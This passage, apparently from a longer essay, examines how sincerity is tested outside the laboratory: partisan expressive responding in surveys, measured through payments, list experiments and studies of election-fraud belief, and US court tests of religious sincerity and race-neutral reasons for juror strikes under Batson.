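In the last study, the researchers offered Democrats and Republicans money for accurate answers about the other party, and the gap shrank. Some people had apparently exaggerated or answered without much thought. But it is unclear what an accurate answer would be, since no one can look up how much a party hates its opponents. People trying to win the money would probably do best by guessing how members of the other party describe themselves. The result shows that people can take the other party's point of view when they have a reason to, but not that this point of view is correct.

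### When suspicion is right

Sometimes people judge others more accurately than they judge themselves. Nicholas Epley and David Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, asked students whether they would buy a daffodil at an upcoming charity sale, and what percentage of their fellow students would. The students guessed on average that 56% of the others would buy one, while 83% said they would do so themselves. At the sale, 43% bought one.

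The students were too generous about everybody, but much more so about themselves. A cynic who expected them to do half of what they promised would have been nearly right. So a gap between how people see themselves and how they see others is weak evidence of undue cynicism unless researchers also measure what people do. Kruger and Gilovich could compare partners' predictions with each other's answers, and Miller and Ratner could compare people who were paid with people who were not. When the only standard is what people say about their own motives, as in the survey of future lawyers, the cynics may be right.

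Charles Bond and three colleagues (2013), in *Overlooking the Obvious*, found that judges who knew which speakers had an incentive to lie could tell lies from truths almost perfectly, because nearly everyone in the experiment did what their incentives favored. Assuming that people act on their incentives would fail badly with blood donors, most of whom would have given blood for nothing. How well this assumption works depends on how many people the incentive influences, which people tend to overestimate.

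This affects how the panel should treat Ruth's recommendation. In the earlier example, she picked Daniel 95% of the time when he was the better candidate and 60% of the time when he was not, so her support raised the chance that he was better from 50% to 61%. A cynical colleague might assume that she would back a friend who was the worse candidate 90% of the time. He would then put the chance at 51% and ignore her, although she has worked with Daniel for ten years. A trusting colleague who assumed 30% would put the chance at 76%. Watching her face would not bring him closer to the right answer, but he might get closer by looking up whom she recommended the last few times a friend applied, and how those people turned out.

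## Surveys and courts: how sincerity is tested outside the laboratory

Ruth's colleagues can look up how her earlier recommendations turned out, but a polling firm that questions thousands of strangers for a few minutes each has no such record. A judge may have to decide in the middle of a trial whether a lawyer means what he has just said. Pollsters and courts can learn so little from people's faces that they have had to find other ways to test sincerity.

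### Answers that cheer for a party

In November 2024, American Democrats thought much better of the economy than Republicans did. By April 2025, with Donald Trump back in office, the reverse was true, according to *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025). The economy can't have become both much better and much worse in five months, so some political scientists suspect *expressive responding*, giving an answer one doesn't believe in order to support one's side.

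Someone who does this is lying in the basic sense, but an honest person could give the same answer. Most people don't know the unemployment rate, so they work out an answer from whatever comes to mind. A Democrat may think first of a friend who lost her job, while a Republican thinks of a cousin who found one. Others may not realise the question is about facts. In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) argue that many partisans treat questions about economic conditions as requests for an opinion.

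Prior and colleagues tried to get past this in two national surveys by paying some people for correct answers and showing others an on-screen appeal to be accurate. Both methods reduced the gap between the parties. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock and three colleagues found that small payments for correct answers cut the gap by more than half. When they also paid a smaller sum for "don't know", the two payments together cut it by about 80%. Without the second payment, someone with no idea of the answer loses nothing by guessing in her party's favour. If a correct answer earns $1 and "don't know" earns 30 cents, a blind guess among five options earns 20 cents on average, so she does better to admit that she doesn't know.

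Later results have been more modest. PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias* summarises Matthew Graham's review of two decades of this research. On average, methods for discouraging expressive responding shrank the difference between the parties by about a quarter, from 19% of the answer scale to 14%. Paying respondents shrank it by about a third.

### What a payment can reveal

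Imagine that Carla dislikes the president and would enjoy saying that unemployment rose this year, though she privately thinks there is a 60% chance that it fell. With a $2 bonus for the right answer, "it fell" is worth $1.20 to her on average and "it rose" is worth 80 cents. Cheering for her party costs her 40 cents. She will answer honestly only if

bonus × (chance that her honest answer is right − chance that the partisan answer is right) > what cheering is worth to her

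If Carla were only 52% sure that unemployment fell, cheering would cost her 8 cents, and she might well think it worth the money. So payments are best at exposing people who are confident that what they say is false. If Carla has talked herself into believing that unemployment rose, she will say so and expect to be paid. Money had the same limit in the debating competitions described earlier.

Payment may change a person's answer by making her think harder or give the answer she expects the researchers to count as correct, so the change doesn't prove she had been lying. *Do you really believe that?* reports that when Republicans and Democrats were paid for estimates about global warming, their average errors were similar, at 3.25°F and 2.88°F. One explanation it offers is that Republicans who deny global warming in public accept it in private. But a Republican who thinks climate scientists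 fake their figures could also earn the money by guessing those figures. On race and crime, the paid estimates matched the attitudes people had stated.

Paying people for accurate answers also reduces partisan bias less when they have never heard a claim before. *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* describes an experiment in which 462 Americans judged 16 news headlines, and those who could earn up to a dollar were more accurate and less biased. In *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024) gave 1,344 people 20 politically sensitive statements that they were unlikely to have seen, and payment did little to reduce the bias. We would expect this if people were guessing sincerely, since nobody can be hiding the truth about a claim they have just seen for the first time.

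Graham kept people from guessing what the researchers thought by asking about the future. In April and May 2025 he had more than 2,800 people predict unpublished government economic statistics, and offered some of them $2 for a correct prediction. Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats by 0.44 of a standard deviation without the bonus and 0.38 with it, and the drop could easily be due to chance. People offered the bonus spent longer on the questions and looked up more information, so they did care about the money. Graham concludes that the gap was mostly genuine. Economists who paid for accurate inflation forecasts around the same election found a partisan gap about 70% smaller. They used another payment scheme and asked only about inflation, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

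### A question that nobody could get wrong

Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks tested people on a question where an honest mistake seemed almost impossible. Donald Trump's press secretary had claimed that Trump's 2017 inauguration drew the largest crowd ever, although photographs showed a much larger one at Barack Obama's in 2009. According to IFLScience's *Trump Supporters and the Emperor's New Crowd Size*, two or three days after Trump's inauguration the researchers showed 1,388 Americans the two photographs, labelled only A and B. They asked some people which inauguration each photograph showed, and others only which photograph contained more people.

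Good Authority's *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration crowd with Obama's* reports that one in seven Trump supporters chose the picture with large empty spaces when asked which of two inauguration photographs showed more people. About 4% of Democrats did the same, presumably through carelessness or mischief. Schaffner and Luks argue that only expressive responding, or knowingly giving a wrong answer to show support, could explain the wrong answers. They are nearly right, but a supporter who recognised the pictures and thought newspapers had chosen misleading ones might have answered about the real crowds instead.

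Ross and Levy's *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump* repeated the study more than two years later with a preregistered plan. The effect was smaller but still there, according to FORRT's *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?*. So some people do tell pollsters things they know are false. But six out of seven Trump supporters gave the true answer even though it was embarrassing, and the method works only when the truth is obvious. Someone who wouldn't deny what a photograph shows might still answer a question about unemployment less than honestly.

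### Whether people believe that the 2020 election was stolen

Most of the beliefs that worry pollsters are harder to check. In surveys after the 2020 election, many Republicans agreed with Trump's false claim that Joe Biden had won through fraud, and commentators wondered how many of them believed it. In *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, Graham and Yair (2022) tested this in several ways, using four online surveys between November 2020 and September 2021.

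Researchers asked some people to say what they really believed, whatever they felt about the politicians involved. Others read the same request with a warning that people sometimes choose answers they don't believe. In a separate test, people could first say how much fraud there had been, or that electing Biden was the wrong decision, so anyone who would have used the main question to express such feelings no longer needed to.

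Graham and Yair also used a *list experiment*, in which participants report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody can tell which ones. One group read four statements, such as "I voted in the election". Another group read the same four plus the claim that Biden won only because of fraud. The first group agreed with 1.17 statements on average and the second with 1.46, so about 28% of all participants must have agreed with the extra one.

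Finally, people could bet on their predictions. In late November 2020, they said who would be president on 21 January and then chose between two tickets for a $100 draw, one that would pay out only if Trump held office that day and one that would pay out only if Biden did. In July 2021, amid rumours that Trump would return to power by the end of August, there was a similar $500 draw.

| Test (Republicans only) | Ordinary question | With the test |
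|---|---|---|
| Request for honesty (scale from 0 to 1) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Request plus warning (scale from 0 to 1) | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Chance to say how much fraud occurred (scale from 0 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Chance to call Biden's election wrong (scale from 0 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| List experiment: Biden won only through fraud | 55% | 53% |
| Bet, November 2020: Trump will be president | 27% | 21% |
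| Bet, July 2021: Trump will return by September | 15% | 14.5% |

(On the scale, 0 means that Biden would definitely have won without fraud, and 1 that fraud definitely explained his victory.)

Only the November bet showed a clear change. About one in five of the Republicans who had predicted that Trump would stay in power backed Biden when money was at stake. Graham and Yair conclude that nearly everyone who endorsed the fraud claim was sincere. The published version, *Expressive Responding and Belief in 2020 Election Fraud* (2024), includes one more request for honesty and reaches the same conclusion.

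The agreement between these different methods is persuasive, since a person who could ignore a request for honesty had no reason to lie in the list experiment. But some of the tests are weaker than they look. The list experiment has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so as many as 12 of the 55 points could reflect insincere answers. If each draw had one winner, a ticket was worth no more than about ten cents, which may be less than the pleasure of backing Trump. The bets were about Trump's return rather than fraud. In July, 55% of Republicans blamed fraud but only 15% expected Trump back by September, so the bets could not test whether most of those who blamed fraud were sincere.

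Careless answers are another problem, because someone who clicks at random looks as steadfast as a true believer. In the July survey, 7.6% of Democrats predicted that Trump would be back in office by September, and 7.3% still did when they could win money. Careless answers probably also account for some of the Republicans' 15%.

Graham and Yair compared answers from two surveys in May 2021 to find out how firmly people believed that fraud explained the election result. About half of the Republicans who blamed fraud said that it "definitely" explained the result, and the others said "probably". In the second survey, the "definitely" group averaged 0.91, close to the top of the scale, and the "probably" group averaged 0.63, not far above complete uncertainty. So people who sincerely say yes may be sure of the belief or may only suspect it.

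### Courts and religious belief

A pollster may only need to know how many people in a group are sincere, but a court has to decide about one person and has more to lose by being wrong. In the United States, religious beliefs can excuse a person from military service, prison rules and some other laws, so judges have to consider whether the person holds those beliefs, though they may not consider whether the beliefs are true.

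Edna Ballard and her son Donald led the "I AM" movement, which taught that the family were divine messengers who could heal the incurable. Prosecutors charged them with fraud for raising money by mail. The trial judge told the jury to decide only whether the Ballards honestly believed their claims, not whether the claims were true. The Supreme Court agreed with him in *United States v. Ballard* (1944), where Justice William Douglas wrote that "men may believe what they cannot prove."

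Two of the dissenters objected to the rule from opposite sides. Chief Justice Harlan Stone thought the government should be free to disprove ordinary factual claims. If a defendant said he had shaken hands with Saint Germain in San Francisco on a certain day, prosecutors should be able to show that he had never been there. Justice Robert Jackson thought the jury had an impossible task, because people judge whether somebody believes something partly by asking whether it is believable. He would have stopped courts from examining anyone's faith.

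Stone's example works because a man could hardly be honestly mistaken about whether he had visited San Francisco. Jackson's objection is harder to answer. Jurors who think faith healing is absurd will tend to find a healer insincere, whatever the judge tells them. But without some test of sincerity, anybody could escape a law, or a charge of fraud, by claiming a religious belief.

In *United States v. Seeger* (1965), the Court considered the case of Daniel Seeger, who refused to fight but preferred to leave open whether God existed. At the time, the law excused only people whose objection came from belief in a Supreme Being. The Court held that a sincere belief qualified if it filled the same place in a person's life as God does in a conventional believer's. It repeated that the truth of a belief is not open to question, but said that whether a person "truly" holds it is a question of fact.

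To decide that question, judges mostly look at what a person has said and done. In *Witmer v. United States* (1955), a man first sought a draft exemption as a farmer, offering to help the war effort by growing food, and later said that his religion forbade him to take any part in war. The Court held that his draft board could reasonably doubt him. But the inconsistency has to be in a person's statements or conduct, not in his theology. In *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981), a Jehovah's Witness quit his factory job when he was moved to making tank turrets, although he was willing to produce steel that might end up in weapons, and another Witness saw nothing wrong with the turrets. The Court refused to hold this against him because it was not for judges to say where he should draw the line.

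Breaking a religion's rules does not settle whether someone sincerely believes in it. In *Reed v. Faulkner* (1988), the case of a Rastafarian prisoner who had sometimes broken the rules of his faith, a federal appeals court pointed out that people can fall short of a religion they sincerely hold. An obvious benefit from claiming a belief is stronger evidence of insincerity. In *United States v. Quaintance* (2010), the founders of a church that treated cannabis as sacred were caught with a large quantity of it. The appeals court upheld a finding that they were insincere, partly because they had hurriedly made a courier a member just before he collected a load.

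This evidence helps show whether a person believes what she says, but not whether she would believe it if she had nothing to gain. A young man who comes to oppose all wars in the month that the army calls him up may have persuaded himself, as the debaters did after learning which side they would argue. If so, he is sincere, and under *Seeger* he should be excused. Judges prefer evidence from before a belief was useful because it is less likely to reflect lying or self-deception, but this preference disadvantages honest people who have only just changed their minds.

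### Neutral reasons for rejecting a juror

The Ballards eventually went free. In 1946 the Supreme Court threw out their case because the court that tried them had kept women off its juries. Lawyers can also shape a jury through *peremptory strikes*, which usually let each side in an American trial reject a certain number of prospective jurors without explaining why.

*Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) limited prosecutors' power to strike jurors without giving a reason. The prosecutor in the trial of James Batson, a Black man, had struck all four Black people in the jury pool, and an all-white jury convicted Batson. The Supreme Court created a three-step procedure. The defence points to signs that the strikes were racial, the prosecutor gives a neutral reason for each, and the judge decides whether the prosecutor discriminated on purpose.

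The middle step is very easy to pass. In *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), a prosecutor said he had struck a potential juror for his long, unkempt hair and his beard, and the Supreme Court held that a reason at this stage need not be persuasive or even plausible. Thurgood Marshall had warned in *Batson* that lawyers would always be able to find neutral reasons, and that they might believe them. He wrote that unconscious racism could lead a prosecutor to see a Black juror as "sullen" or "distant" when he would not have thought the same of a white juror who behaved identically.

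In *Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications* (2007), Samuel Sommers and Michael Norton asked college students, law students and practising lawyers to play the prosecutor in the trial of a Black defendant and strike one of two jurors. One was a journalist who had written about police misconduct, and the other was sceptical of statistical evidence. The researchers used photographs to vary which juror was Black. Participants were more likely to strike each man when he was Black, but they rarely mentioned race. Instead, they cited the journalist's writing or the other man's scepticism, depending on whom they had struck.

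Both reasons were good, so no judge could have caught a participant by asking for a reason. Like the studies of police chiefs and college applicants, the experiment can't show how many participants knew what they were doing. A lawyer who does know will presumably give the same answer as one who doesn't.

### Comparing how similar people were treated

Since sincere and insincere reasons sound alike, courts check whether a lawyer applied a reason evenly. If a prosecutor says he struck a Black woman from the jury pool because she knew a witness, the judge can see whether he kept white jurors who also knew a witness. The Supreme Court used this comparison in *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005) and rejected the argument that the jurors must match in every respect, because potential jurors are "not products of a set of cookie cutters".

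The Supreme Court used this method most fully in *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019). Doug Evans prosecuted Curtis Flowers six times for the same four murders. According to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Supreme Court Rules for Man on Mississippi Death Row in Racial Bias Case*, Evans struck 41 of the 42 Black prospective jurors he could have struck. Even if an unbiased prosecutor had good reasons to strike 80% of them, which is implausibly high, he would strike 41 or more only about once in a thousand times, assuming each decision was independent.

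Such a figure shows that something was wrong across the six trials, but not which strikes were at fault, so the Court also compared individual jurors. At the sixth trial, Evans removed one Black woman partly because she knew people connected with the case, yet he kept white jurors who knew members of Flowers's family without asking them about it. The prosecution asked the five Black jurors it struck 145 questions, or 29 each, and the 11 white jurors it accepted 12 questions, or about one each. Anyone who is asked 29 questions will probably say something that sounds like a reason to reject her. Ruth did something similar in reverse when she kept rereading Daniel's letters until they seemed favourable.

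The Court reversed the conviction 7–2, finding that the state had discriminated on purpose. But the comparison would have looked the same if Evans had sincerely believed every reason he gave. Such a comparison is good evidence that a stated reason is not the whole cause of a decision, but weaker evidence that the speaker knows this.

Somebody also has to make the comparison. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled on another of Evans's cases, the trial of Terry Pitchford, in which Evans had struck four of five Black prospective jurors. The trial judge skipped the third step of *Batson* by never giving the defence a chance to rebut Evans's reasons (Denning, *Case Summary*, 2026). Pitchford later argued that Evans had removed Black people whose family and living circumstances matched those of white people he kept (Criminal Legal News, *SCOTUS Holds Mississippi Supreme Court Unreasonably Applied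 Batson and Unreasonably Found Waiver*). The Mississippi Supreme Court held that Pitchford had given up the right to make this argument, but the US Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that this conclusion was unreasonable. It did not decide whether Evans had discriminated (Mississippi Public Broadcasting, *Supreme Court sides with Mississippi death row inmate in jury discrimination case*), and it did not automatically grant a new trial.

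Pollsters can make the same kind of comparison by asking people about two events that differ in who benefited. The Pew Research Center found that only about a fifth of Trump's voters thought the 2020 election had been run well, but more than nine in ten thought the same of the 2024 election, which he won. Far more people voted by post in 2020 because of the pandemic, but such a large change is hard to explain by the voting arrangements alone. The change suggests that many of the people whom Graham and Yair found to be sincere believed in fraud partly because their candidate had lost.

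### Which test answers which question

| Method | What it can show | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Payment or bet | Whether a person believes something that can later be checked | She has persuaded herself, or values cheering more than the money |
| List experiment | How many people in a group hold a belief | It reveals nothing about any one person |
| Plain falsehood, such as the photographs | That some people say what they don't believe | Most disputed claims are not plainly false |
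| Earlier words and conduct | Whether a belief is older than its benefits | It counts against honest people who recently changed their minds |
| Demand for a neutral reason | Whether a person can think of one | Nearly everybody can |
| Comparison of similar cases | Whether a person applies her stated reason evenly | She has made too few decisions, or the cases differ in too many ways |

The panel could ask Ruth to bet on Daniel, but only on an outcome they can observe, such as whether he meets his targets in his first year, because nobody will ever learn how Priya would have done in the same job. If Ruth accepts the bet, her colleagues will know that she believes in him, but they probably thought so already.

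Her colleagues would learn more by comparing the last 20 applications she marked. They could pick out every letter that calls someone "independent" and check whether she counted the word in favour of people she knew and against people she didn't. One such pair of letters might be a coincidence. If there were ten, she would have to identify another difference between the cases that she had applied all along, and her colleagues could check that too. They would not need to decide whether she had noticed what she was doing.

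In 2018, Washington State adopted a jury selection rule that lets judges decide whether to allow a lawyer's peremptory strike of a potential juror without deciding whether his stated reason is sincere. The judge must refuse the strike if an objective observer, aware that bias can be unconscious, could view race as a factor in it. She does not have to find that the lawyer discriminated on purpose or lied about his reason. As a result, she will sometimes refuse a strike that the lawyer made for exactly the reason he gave.
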